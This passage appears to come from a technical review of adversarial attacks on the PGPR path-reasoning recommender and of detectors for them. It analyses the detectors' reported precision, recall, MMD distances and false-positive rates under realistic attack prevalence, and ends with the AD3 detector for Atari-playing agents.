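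The lower baseline is probably the fairer comparison. All four quality measures in the 2022 baseline match, to three decimals, the results that Xian and colleagues published for PGPR in 2019, so the baseline looks like a copy of the published row. But the attacks covered only the first 10,000 of the 22,363 users. PGPR's results also vary between experiments. Xian and colleagues reported an NDCG of 5.042 on the mobile-phone data, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.559 on the same data with no attack. A rerun that gives 4.654 instead of 5.449 on the beauty data would therefore not be unusual.

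If 4.654 is the right baseline, the counterfactual attack improved the recommendations, which is hard to believe. More likely, its result came from a different run than the other five, in which case its true effect is unknown. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack did little harm because a state assembled from parts of real states still resembles those PGPR was trained on.

The other strong attacks made recommendations much worse whichever baseline is right. Under the l1 attack, the share of users whose top ten included a correct product fell from 14.0% to 6.6%, measured against the 2020 baseline. On the phone data, l1 cut NDCG by 40% and l∞ by 30%. On the clothing data, l∞ cut it by 53% and l1 by 43%.

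The table doesn't rank the methods, because ε differs from row to row, and JSMA and DeepFool have no ε. The papers also don't give the usual size of the numbers in PGPR's vectors, so moving each one by 0.5 could be a slight change or an overwhelming one. Neither paper includes a test with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from using the gradient rather than from changing the input at all.

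The weakness of the l2 attack is the strangest result. On the clothing data, it even raised NDCG slightly, from 3.104 to 3.136. Cao and colleagues partly attribute the weakness to the small size of the disturbance. But by the formula above, with ε = 1.0 and 400 values, the l2 change has a length of 20, twice that of the l∞ change with ε = 0.5. Wang and colleagues increased ε to 20, saw no more damage, and concluded that attacks on embeddings behave differently from attacks on pixels. That may be true, but the program may also have scaled the change differently from the formula, in which case the l2 rows mostly describe a very weak attack.

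### From altered vectors to false clicks

Changing the state inside a running system would probably take an insider or an intruder, but that attacker may not need to know the recommender's parameters. In Huang and colleagues' Atari experiments, changes computed on a separately trained program still lowered the target's performance, though by less when the attacker knew less about the target.

False clicks could hardly produce the same changes in PGPR. A false purchase might add a link to the graph, but it wouldn't change any of the 400 numbers in an existing state, because those come from stored vectors that stay fixed until the owner retrains the system.

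A recommender that computes its state from the user's recent history, like the music feed, is more exposed, but the attacker first has to find a way to change that history. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, describe several ways to do this, including malware on the user's device and forged requests, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send the shop a click that the user never made.

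Even then, the attacker can only add or replace real items. A gradient calculation might produce the vector (0.60, −0.30, 0.20) when the shop sells no item with that vector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) treats this as a general obstacle called the *inverse feature-mapping problem*, in which altered vectors don't map one-to-one back to real objects.

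Yue and colleagues use the gradient to find the few items in a user's history that matter most and apply FGSM to those items' vectors. As an approximation, they then replace each item with the real one whose vector is closest in direction to the altered vector. To make the changes hard to notice, they limit the number of replacements and require each new item to resemble the old one. The altered histories still made the recommendations significantly worse.

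The approximation can go badly wrong. In the three-number example, suppose the state is the vector of the last item clicked. The l∞ attack would move it from (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, −0.30, 0.20). If the closest other item in the shop is (0.40, −0.30, 0.00), switching to that item changes each value by −0.10. According to the same gradient, the error then falls by 0.5 instead of rising by the 1.1 the attacker intended.

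Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, made the same criticism and started from real items instead. For each item in the catalogue, their attacker estimates how much adding it to a user's history would promote the target once the system has trained on it, then keeps the item with the highest estimate. This attack outperformed the gradient-based ones on five datasets.

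Attacks that use real items can also be detected. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that attacks that choose items only because their vectors are close produce histories that don't look like anyone's behaviour, and that modern defences detect them easily. Newer attacks try to fix this. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) trains a program to pick which parts of a history to alter, and rewards it both for the damage done and for keeping the history consistent with its usual pattern. A detector tested only on altered vectors hasn't been tested on either kind of history.

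*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) argues that fake accounts are the more realistic route because most attackers can't alter a real customer's history. A fake account can rate or click on any item, but its ratings have to stay on the ordinary scale, since the system would filter out or flag anything else. It therefore can't make a single enormous change, as an l1 attack might. Its clicks also change only its own state, so they affect other users only through training. The attacker doesn't need a gradient to plan these clicks. *CheatAgent* (2025) describes earlier attacks that used reinforcement learning to find effective fake profiles, and others that copied the profiles of real users.

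## A detector that reads the recommender's own choices

Wang and colleagues' detector, like the one Cao and colleagues built in 2020, examines the paths that PGPR chose and ignores its state. The six attacks on PGPR alter the state in very different ways, from shifting every number slightly to swapping in parts of another state. A detector that examined the state would have to recognise each kind of change, and Wang and colleagues decided against this because it makes the modelling harder.

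Attacks that alter the input in different ways may still push the recommender towards similar choices. An attacker can alter 400 numbers in many ways, but PGPR can choose from at most 250 links at each hop. The detector misses any attack that changes none of PGPR's choices, but such an attack does no harm. The limited number of links doesn't prove that different attacks lead to similar choices, so both papers also report attempts to measure this.

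### From a path to a probability

The detector receives an embedding for each of the four nodes in a path, and possibly the link vectors too, since the papers describe the input loosely. An attacked path is still a chain of real nodes joined by real links. The attack alters only the state that the policy received, so no single embedding in the path looks abnormal. The detector therefore has to rely on which nodes appear together, such as a user followed by products unlike anything that user buys.

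The embeddings enter a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) one at a time. A GRU is a small network that keeps a running summary of a sequence, in this case a list of 32 numbers. If a_t is the embedding at step t and h_{t−1} is the summary so far, the GRU calculates:

- Update gate: z_t = σ(W_z a_t + U_z h_{t−1})
- Reset gate: r_t = σ(W_r a_t + U_r h_{t−1})
- Candidate summary: ĥ_t = tanh(W_h a_t + U_h(r_t ∘ h_{t−1}))
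- New summary: h_t = (1 − z_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + z_t ∘ ĥ_t

The W and U terms are tables of weights that the detector learns. The function σ maps each number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range −1 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. The reset gate controls how much of the old summary goes into the candidate, and the update gate controls how much of the candidate goes into the new summary. If one number in the summary is 0.8, its candidate is −0.4 and its update gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

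The third line above is the standard form. Both papers instead give a version that calculates the reset gate but never uses it, which is probably a mistake in the text.

Cao and colleagues chose a small summary to filter out noise. The GRU also takes little compute to run. With 100-dimensional embeddings, it has about 12,700 weights, compared with about 400,000 in PGPR's policy and value networks.

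The next stage is *attention*, which weights the steps by how much they seem to matter. In the 2022 version:

- Weights: α_t = softmax(W_e e + b_e)_t
- Weighted summary: att = Σ α_t h_t
- Output: p = softmax(W_att att + b_att)

Here e combines the embeddings with the GRU's summaries, and the b terms are learned constants. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the four steps score 0, 0, 1 and 2, their weights are about 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61, so the weighted summary depends mostly on the last node. The output stage then scores "attacked" and "normal". Scores of 1.5 and 0.1, respectively, would give an attack probability of about 0.80.

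In its second half, the 2020 version instead multiplies each embedding by its attention weight, passes the results through a GRU again, and calculates a probability at every step, p_t = σ(W_out out_t + b_out), where out_t is the GRU's output. In principle, this would let an operator stop a suspicious walk before it reached a product. But the first node is always the user, with or without an attack, so the first probability can't be much use. Cao and colleagues also don't explain how they turned four probabilities into one decision about the path. The 2022 version avoids that problem by pooling the steps into a single answer.

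It is unclear whether the detector itself changed. Every detection score in the 2020 paper matches the one in the 2022 article to three decimals. Two different networks would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the equations in one of the two publications probably do not describe the program that produced the scores.

### Training on labelled paths

The detector is a supervised classifier trained on paths labelled "normal" or "attacked". Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, which for each path is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct label. For a path that the detector gives a 0.8 probability of being attacked, the cross-entropy is 0.22 if the path was attacked and 1.61 if it was normal.

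Both papers write the loss as −y log(p), where y is the label and p is the predicted probability. This works if y and p each have one entry for "normal" and one for "attacked". With a single probability per step, as in the 2020 version, normal paths (y = 0) would add nothing to the loss, so the detector could reach zero loss by flagging everything. The program presumably included the missing term for normal paths.

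Beauty users had an average of 127.51 paths, and the classifier was trained and validated on the first 100,000 paths, split 80 to 20. If the file lists paths user by user, these came from no more than about 780 users. Training used dropout, which switches off a random half of the classifier's units at each step to discourage it from memorising its examples.

Cao and colleagues trained on l1 attacks with ε = 0.1. Wang and colleagues report using l∞ attacks with ε = 0.5 in their set-up section, but in their results section they report the same l1 attack as in 2020. The discrepancy may not matter much, because the two attacks had almost the same effect on PGPR's choices.

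### How far each attack moved the choices

Both papers compare normal and attacked choices using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a statistical distance between two sets of samples. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes a search over smooth functions for the one whose average on one sample most exceeds its average on the other. The MMD is the difference between those two averages.

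In practice, a program calculates this gap with a *kernel*, a function k that scores the similarity of two vectors. The papers use a radial basis function, which is usually 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For vectors x and x′ from one sample and y and y′ from the other:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 among normal choices, 0.60 among attacked choices and 0.37 between the two groups. The squared MMD is 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.36, so the MMD is 0.60. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero.

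Each figure below is an average over 40 batches of 500 samples from the beauty data. Wang and colleagues used only the embedding of the last step in each path, to represent the recommended item. All paths for a user start at the same node, and normal and attacked paths overlap less with each hop, so an attack should show most clearly at the last step.

| Choices | Distance from normal choices | Distance from l1-attacked choices |
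|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.121 | 0.620 |
| l1 | 0.604 | 0.010 |
| l∞ | 0.570 | 0.011 |
| JSMA | 0.412 | 0.034 |
| Counterfactual | 0.232 | 0.273 |
| DeepFool | 0.177 | 0.458 |
| l2 | 0.016 | 0.573 |

The l1, l∞ and JSMA attacks moved PGPR's choices a long way from normal and to nearly the same place. This is good evidence for the idea behind the detector, particularly because JSMA uses the policy's choices while the other two attacks use its value estimates. But the choices under DeepFool are much closer to normal ones than to those under l1, and the l2 attack hardly moved the choices, so both papers go too far in concluding that the attacked choices are close to each other whatever the attack.

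The figures are probably squared distances, though neither paper says so. MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from normal to l1 can't be longer than the route through JSMA. Yet 0.604 is more than 0.412 + 0.034 = 0.446. The square roots do fit, since 0.78 is less than 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. (If the authors instead changed the kernel's width from row to row, the rows are not strictly comparable.)

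If they are squared distances, they also show the direction in which each attack moved the choices. The normal choices, the l1-attacked choices and those from a third attack form a triangle whose three sides are known, so the cosine rule gives the angle at the normal corner between l1's shift and the other attack's. For JSMA, the cosine is (0.412 + 0.604 − 0.034) / (2 × √(0.412 × 0.604)) = 0.98, or an angle of about 10°. The angle is about 8° for l∞, 41° for the counterfactual attack and 60° for DeepFool. Two unrelated shifts would be about 90° apart, so DeepFool's effect is only loosely related to l1's, even though it also made the recommendations much worse. The l2 shift is too small for its angle to be meaningful.

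### Why normal choices differ from normal choices

The 0.121 in the first row is the oddest figure in the table. That row should compare normal choices with other normal choices, so the figure should be close to zero, but it is more than seven times the figure for the l2 attack.

Random sampling does not explain this. MMD estimates are biased upward, but a bound from Gretton and colleagues implies that the squared estimate for two samples of 500 from the same distribution averages at most 0.004 if the kernel never exceeds 1. A kernel with larger values would raise that limit, but it would also raise the l2 figure, which is only 0.016. Two other comparisons in the table suggest how large the noise is. Comparing l1-attacked choices with themselves gives 0.010, and the distance between normal and l1-attacked choices appears as both 0.604 and 0.620, which should be equal.

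The two sets of normal choices probably came from different sources, perhaps two separate runs of PGPR or two groups of users. Neither paper explains the figure. If ordinary variation between runs is about 0.121, then DeepFool's 0.177 and the counterfactual attack's 0.232 are not far above it, and a detector might partly learn to tell one run from another. This is a particular worry for the counterfactual attack, whose recommendation scores also seem to come from a different run. Neither paper includes the simple control of training the same detector to separate two unattacked runs. This doubt hardly affects the results for l1, l∞ and JSMA, whose distances are much larger.

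The papers also report no significance test. The usual MMD statistic has no convenient threshold, as *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) explains, so researchers typically set one by resampling or permutation. In a permutation test, they pool the two samples, split them again at random many times, and recalculate the MMD each time. The observed value is significant if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recalculated ones. The 2025 paper proposes a variant whose values follow a bell curve when the two distributions are equal, so it doesn't need the repeated splitting, but it is slightly less sensitive.

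Even a significant distance between two samples would not show that a program can classify a single path. Suppose half of normal paths end at a feature word instead of a product, and an attack raises that share to 80%. A batch of 500 normal paths would clearly differ from a batch of 500 attacked ones. But if normal and attacked paths are equally common, a path that ends at a word has only a 62% chance of being attacked.

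Something like this may have happened in the beauty data. Xian and colleagues found that only about 60 of each user's 125 sampled paths ended at a product. The detection data contain about 127 paths per user, so they probably include paths that ended elsewhere. Part of the MMD may therefore reflect where attacked walks end rather than which products they reach.

The detector's success rate is better evidence. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2008) points out that a classifier trained to separate two samples also measures the distance between them. Unlike the MMD in the table, the detector also takes the user and the intermediate nodes as input, so it could flag a product that is ordinary but wrong for that user.

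### What the detector assumes

The operator needs labelled examples of at least one attack. In practice, this means attacking their own recommender, which requires access to its gradients. The examples labelled "normal" also have to be clean. If somebody had already poisoned PGPR's training data, the detector would learn to treat the poisoned recommender's choices as normal.

This may help explain why the 2022 article calls the detector "white-box", when the 2020 paper and the 2021 preprint by Wang and colleagues call it "black-box". Even the finished detector isn't fully black-box. It needs the embeddings, so an outside auditor who saw only the recommended products could not run it. "White-box" could describe the access needed to make the training examples, or the kind of attack the detector is meant to catch. The 2022 article may also have just replaced "black-box" with "white-box" throughout,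 since it refers to "query-based white-box attacks", and query-based attacks are normally black-box.

The other main assumption is that unknown attacks shift the recommender's choices in a similar direction to the known one. Suppose normal paths cluster around (0, 0) and l1-attacked paths cluster around (4, 0). A detector trained on these two clusters might draw its boundary halfway between them and flag every path whose first coordinate is above 2. It would catch an attack that moved the choices to (3.5, 0.5) but miss one that moved them to (0, 4), although the second is further from normal.

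The experiments do not test this assumption for an attacker who wants to promote a product. A seller who steered walks towards one shampoo would move PGPR's choices towards an ordinary product, possibly in a direction that none of the six attacks took. The detector therefore doesn't need to know how the state was altered, but it may work only for some attackers' goals.

Normal behaviour also has to stay roughly the same. When the operator retrains PGPR's embeddings from scratch, the individual numbers take on new meanings, so the old detector's weights no longer match them. The operator would have to attack the new version, collect new labelled paths and retrain the detector.

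## How its detection rate was measured and what the scores mean

On the beauty data, the detector caught 79% to 90% of attacked paths for five of the six attacks, and 12% for the sixth. The test used equal numbers of attacked and normal paths. Where attacks are rare, most of the detector's alarms would be false.

### The test

The researchers saved PGPR's paths for the beauty, phone and clothing data in files, with and without an attack. PGPR gave each user an average of 122 to 128 paths, so a file covering all the experiment's 10,000 users would hold more than 1.2 million. The detector had already used the first 100,000 paths for training and validation. To test it, the researchers drew 100,000 paths at random from each file.

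Neither paper mentions removing the training and validation paths before drawing the test paths. If they stayed in, they made up about 8% of the test paths, which would have only a small effect on the scores. Even if the detector classified all of them correctly, a test recall of 0.890 would mean about 0.88 on new paths.

If the files list paths user by user, most test paths belong to users who did not appear in the training data, so the scores reflect how well the detector works on new users. Training and test paths on each dataset come from the same recommender, so the scores don't show how well the detector would work on a different one. Neither paper reports how much the scores vary between training runs.

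### Which attack the detector trained on

The claim that the detector generalises depends on which attacks were new to it, but the 2022 article contradicts itself about the training attack, naming both l∞ and l1. A February 2020 draft by Cao and colleagues contains the same contradiction, while their published paper names only l1.

If the detector trained on l1, its l1 score measures how well it recognises a familiar attack, and its l∞ score is evidence that it generalises. If it trained on l∞, the roles are reversed. Either way, the test is not demanding, because the two attacks have such similar effects. The claim that the detector generalises therefore depends on the JSMA, DeepFool and counterfactual attacks, which are new to it in both cases. The researchers report detection scores for these three only on the beauty data, and the tests on phones and clothing used only forms of FGSM.

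The draft already contains the same scores, and it describes the simpler network of the 2022 article, which pools the steps of a path into one answer. The equations in the published 2020 paper, which give a probability at every step, therefore probably don't describe the detector that produced the scores.

*A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) criticises the detector for covering only FGSM-based and strategically timed attacks, and concludes that it can't detect other types. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) repeats the criticism. Both overlook the JSMA and DeepFool results in the 2020 paper. A narrower version of the criticism is valid, because every attack tested was meant only to make recommendations worse.

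### The scores

The table gives every score for the main attacks. The last column is not in either paper.

| Data | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | l1, ε = 0.1 | 0.919 | 0.890 | 0.904 | 7.8% |
| Beauty | l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.871 | 0.894 | 7.8% |
| Beauty | DeepFool | 0.915 | 0.840 | 0.876 | 7.8% |
| Beauty | JSMA | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 7.8% |
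| Beauty | Counterfactual | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.898 | 9.9% |
| Beauty | l2, ε = 1.0 | 0.605 | 0.119 | 0.199 | 7.8% |
| Phones | l1, ε = 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.791 | 19.4% |
| Phones | l1, ε = 1.0 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.817 | 19.4% |
| Phones | l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.795 | 0.752 | 0.773 | 19.4% |
| Phones | l2, ε = 1.0 | 0.754 | 0.593 | 0.664 | 19.3% |
| Clothing | l1, ε = 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.866 | 0.888 | 8.5% |
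| Clothing | l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.912 | 0.879 | 0.895 | 8.5% |
| Clothing | l2, ε = 1.0 | 0.541 | 0.099 | 0.168 | 8.4% |

The false-positive rate follows from the other scores if the test contained equal numbers of normal and attacked paths. Suppose there are N of each. With recall R and false-positive rate F, the detector raises R × N correct alarms and F × N false ones, so its precision is P = R / (R + F). Rearranging gives:

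F = R × (1 − P) / P

For the l1 attack on the beauty data, the false-positive rate is 0.890 × 0.081 / 0.919, or 7.8%, assuming equal numbers of normal and attacked paths. If there were twice as many normal paths, the rate would be half as high. The researchers describe drawing 100,000 paths from each file, which suggests the numbers were equal.

Five of the six beauty rows have almost exactly the same false-positive rate, although their recall ranges from 0.119 to 0.890. This would be expected if the researchers ran one detector on the same normal paths each time and changed only the attacked ones. The counterfactual row is the exception. If its false-positive rate had also been 7.8%, its recall of 0.895 would have given a precision of 0.920, not 0.900. This test probably used different normal paths or a different trained detector, which adds to the signs that the counterfactual results came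 from a separate run.

The l2 result looks worse in the derived rates than in its precision. On the beauty data, the detector flagged 11.9% of l2 paths and 7.8% of normal paths. On the clothing data, it flagged 9.9% of l2 paths and 8.4% of normal paths. Cao and colleagues describe the l2 result as high precision and low recall, but flagging paths at random would give a precision of 0.5 in this test, so the 0.605 on beauty isn't high.

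F1 has a similar problem. A program that flagged every path would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.667. The detector's F1 for l2 on the phone data is slightly lower, at 0.664, even though the detector separates the two groups to some extent.

Neither paper explains why the detector does worse on phones, where it flags almost one normal path in five. The type of node at which a path ends may be part of the reason. Xian and colleagues found that 94% of PGPR's sampled paths on the phone data ended at a product, compared with about 48% on beauty and clothing. If attacks changed how often paths ended at a product on beauty and clothing, the detector could easily have used that change to spot them. The change would have been smaller on phones if nearly all paths there ended at products with or without an attack. Three datasets are too few to establish this, but a test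 restricted to paths that end at products would settle it. PGPR discards the other paths before it recommends anything, so catching an attack on them doesn't help a shopper.

### Weaker and rarer attacks

Wang and colleagues also varied the l1 attack on the beauty data. Their results table has two blocks of scores, both with the heading "Frequency", and the values in one block are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.3. These are more likely to be attack strengths. If they were frequencies, the detector would have caught 87% of paths when the attacker altered 8% of steps, but only 40% when the attacker altered 11.8%. Read as values of ε, they fit the main l1 result, where ε = 0.1 gave a recall of 0.890:

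| ε | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.890 | 0.927 |

On this reading, an attacker could avoid most alarms by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.02. The attack would also do less damage, but the papers' tables give no damage figures for such small changes, so it is hard to tell whether the reduction would be worthwhile for the attacker.

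The other block does seem to vary how often the attacker interferes. Wang and colleagues say that 11.8% of "examples" are attacks in the lowest case, but that can't be the share of attacked paths in the test, because a recall of 0.401 and a false-positive rate of 7.8% would then give a precision of about 0.41, and they report 0.837. The 11.8% is probably the share of steps that the attacker altered.

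PGPR takes three steps per path. If the attacker altered 11.8% of steps and never more than one in the same path, about 35% of paths would contain an altered step. The other 65% would be normal paths in a file labelled "attacked". The next table compares the share of altered paths with the recall.

| Steps altered | Paths with an altered step, if spread as widely as possible | Recall |
|---|---|---|
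| 11.8% | 35% | 0.401 |
| 27.9% | 84% | 0.829 |
| 31.6% | 95% | 0.879 |
| 45.1% | 100% | 0.908 |
| 57.9% | 100% | 0.912 |

The two columns move together so closely that the fall in recall may come mostly from the labels. The detector may have caught most of the paths that the attacker altered and correctly passed the others. This is an inference, because neither paper explains how the researchers labelled unaltered paths. Recall may also have fallen because an attacker who times the attack strategically and rarely interferes alters only the recommender's most confident choices, which are the hardest to overturn.

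### When attacks are rare

A precision of 0.919 applies only when half of all paths come from an attack. The next table varies that share while holding the detector's recall for the l1 attack and its false-positive rate fixed.

| Share of paths under attack | Precision, beauty | Precision, phones | Precision, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 80% | 91% |
| 8% | 50% | 26% | 47% |
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 9% |
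| 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |

If 1% of 10,000 beauty paths were attacked, the detector would catch 89 of the 100 attacked paths but also flag about 770 normal ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.8% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher attack probability before raising an alarm, but would then miss more attacks. Neither paper shows how far recall would fall, because each reports only one pair of precision and recall values per attack. A curve showing recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% would be more useful to an operator than any score in the papers.

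Music streaming offers one of the few public figures on how common false feedback is. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer, a French streaming service, were fraudulent. For AI-generated tracks, Deezer (2026) put the rate at up to 85% in 2025, depending on the month, although these tracks made up no more than 3% of all streams. The true rates may be higher, since Deezer can count only the fraud it detects. The UN's intellectual-property agency, WIPO, describes businesses that openly sell fake streams and advertise that they can get past the services' anti-fraud systems.

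With the beauty detector's error rates, about half of alarms would be correct at a prevalence of 8%, and about 98% at 85%, so checking the riskiest group separately would make a large difference. Deezer already treats that group, AI-generated tracks, differently. According to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company began excluding these tracks from its algorithmic recommendations in 2025 and now plans to remove those used for streaming fraud.

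However, these rates are for fake streams, which anyone with enough accounts can produce. Altering a recommender's internal state probably takes an intruder or an insider, so the attacks Cao and colleagues studied likely have a prevalence far below 8%, and zero at most companies on most days.

A detector can also score very well on a measure that ignores how rare attacks are. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) examined detectors of fake user profiles and reported their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake profile a higher score than a random genuine one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One simple method had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 against profiles copied from real users, but its average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57. Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct as the detector catches more of the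 fakes. Few profiles were fake (27 of 571 test profiles on one dataset), so even a small false-positive rate produced many false alarms.

### Combining a user's paths

Both papers score each path separately. An operator could instead count the alarms across all 127 or so paths of a beauty user. If the alarms were independent, a user under the l1 attack would set off 113 on average, and a normal user about 10. These counts would typically vary by only three or four, so any threshold near the midpoint would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

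The alarms are not independent, though, because a user's paths overlap. Xian and colleagues found that the valid paths of a user in the beauty dataset led to only about 37 different products. A shopper with unusual tastes might therefore set off alarms on most of their paths without any attack.

A standard formula estimates that if the alarms on any two paths have correlation ρ, n paths provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent paths. For 127 paths, that is about nine independent paths at a correlation of 0.1 and about two at 0.5.

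If there are only two independent paths and the operator acts only when both raise an alarm, recall falls from 89% to about 79% and the false-positive rate falls from 7.8% to 0.6%. If 1% of users are under attack, about 57% of the alarms are then correct, up from 10%. With nine independent paths, nearly all the alarms would be correct. But if the paths were perfectly correlated, combining them would gain nothing. The researchers could have measured the gain by counting alarms per user in their files, but neither paper gives this count.

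### Which attacks get through

Cao and colleagues attribute the low recall on l2 to the small MMD distance between l2-attacked choices and normal ones. That explanation fits l2 but not the other attacks. DeepFool's choices were less than half as far from normal as JSMA's, yet the detector caught more DeepFool paths. The counterfactual attack also moved PGPR's choices less than JSMA did, yet recall on it was the highest on the beauty data.

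One reason may be that the MMD figures cover only the last node of each path, while DeepFool might lead PGPR along unusual routes to fairly ordinary products. The smaller MMD values are also hard to trust because two sets of normal choices differ by an unexplained distance.

The detector may miss only attacks that do no harm. The l2 results on clothing support this, since the attack did not reduce recommendation quality and the detector caught little of it. On phones, l2 reduced NDCG by about 16%, and the detector caught 59% of the attacked paths.

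The beauty data are harder to interpret because l2 reduced NDCG by 2% against the 2020 baseline but by 16% against the 2022 one. If the larger loss is correct, the detector missed an attack about as harmful as the one it usually caught on phones. The detection scores fit the smaller loss better. A recall of 11.9% would be expected if the l2 attack had changed only about one path in twenty, and the detector had caught those as often as l1 paths and treated the rest as normal.

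By contrast, the detector caught 89.5% of the counterfactual attack's paths even though that attack was nearly harmless. A security team may still find an alarm about a harmless intrusion useful. But if this test used a separate run of PGPR, some of those alarms may have come from differences between runs.

The average score for each attack doesn't show whether the missed paths were the harmful ones. The attack may have left the 11% of l1 paths that the detector missed unchanged, or those paths may lead to the worst recommendations. A direct test would remove every flagged path, rank products with PGPR using the rest, and measure NDCG again. This would also show how much false alarms reduce recommendation quality, because removing normal paths can remove good recommendations. Neither paper includes this test.

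Researchers can also address the problem when they choose their test cases. *GuardAgent* (2026), which presents a detector for recommenders built on language models, focuses on pairs of genuine and altered item descriptions where the attack raised the item's ranking. Recall on these pairs therefore counts only successful attacks. The same figure for PGPR would be useful.

### How early the detector notices

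Cao and colleagues present early detection as the problem they want to solve, but neither paper measures how long the detector takes to notice an attack. The 2022 version judges a path only when it is complete, which could still be early enough to stop a single bad recommendation if the check runs before the shopper sees the product.

For an attack that continues over many recommendations, the natural measure is detection delay, the average number of recommendations between the attack's start and the first correct alarm. This has to be reported with the average number of normal recommendations between false alarms, because a detector that flagged every recommendation would have no delay.

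Suppose that an attacker starts altering the state of every beauty user at some moment, and that the operator checks one path from each user in turn. Treating the users as independent, the reported scores for the l1 attack imply the following:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Average delay at a recall of 0.890 | Average delay at a recall of 0.401 | Normal users between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
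| One flagged path | 1.1 users | 2.5 users | 13 |
| Five flagged paths in a row | 7 users | about 160 users | about 376,000 |

Waiting for five flagged paths in a row makes false alarms extremely rare and adds little delay in detecting a strong attack. For an attack with a recall of 0.401, the delay is more than twenty times as long. If the attacker alters only a few users' states, five flagged paths in a row may never occur, and the operator would need a different rule.

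No figures on detection delay exist for false feedback, where delay matters most because so much of the attack happens early. A useful test would measure how many false clicks the recommender had accepted before the alarm.

### Replication

No one seems to have independently replicated the detector, and its authors do not seem to have released its code. The 2022 article only adds rows to the 2020 detection scores. The surveys from 2021 and 2023 describe the detector but do not run it. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (2023), a replication study of recommenders that reason along paths, covers PGPR but not the detector.

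Repeating the experiment should be fairly easy, because Xian and colleagues published PGPR's code, the Amazon data are public, and the detector is small. Training the detector once on l1 and once on l∞, then testing both versions on paths from a fresh, unattacked run of PGPR, could settle the contradiction about the training attack and measure the false-positive rate directly.

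## Detectors trained only on normal behaviour

The classifier built for PGPR had to learn from attacked paths, so it may miss an attack that shifts the recommender's choices in an unfamiliar direction. Other detectors learn only a system's normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. They don't need examples of attacks, but they need a record of normal behaviour that is free of attacks and doesn't go out of date. Such a record is easier to get for a video game than for a shop.

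### Counting which action follows which

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) introduced the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) for programs, or *agents*, that play Atari games. Given an agent's last action, the probability of each possible next action is much the same from one game to the next. AD3 looks for changes in these probabilities and ignores the picture on the screen.

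It first counts how often each action follows each other action over 12 games without an attack. In each of 24 more clean games, it compares that game's counts so far with this record at every step. It sets its alarm threshold at a high percentile of the differences, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For current probabilities p and recorded probabilities q, this is the sum of p × ln(p / q).

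Suppose that in the record, after moving up, the agent moves up again 80% of the time and down 20% of the time. If the figures in the present game are 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.007. If an attack changes them to 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.38.

Early in a game there are few pairs to count, so the divergence is high even without an attack. In Pong, AD3 therefore skips the first 400 steps. After that, it raises an alarm only if the divergence is above the threshold for most of a 200-step window. Tekgul and Marchal word this rule loosely, but their setting of 0.9 probably means 90% of the steps. The Pong threshold is the largest divergence in the 24 clean games.

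AD3 was tested on three games, with three agents per game, trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. Each agent faced five attacks that changed no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range. One was FGSM. The other four reuse a single change for many frames, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one at each step. OSFW calculates this change from the first states of each episode, while OSFW(U), UAP-S and UAP-O prepare it in advance. In Pong, where the DQN agent normally won by the full 21 points, three of the five attacks made it lose by 21.

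| Game | Steps before the first possible alarm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | about 600 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | about 600 (400 for PPO) | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Breakout | about 100 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

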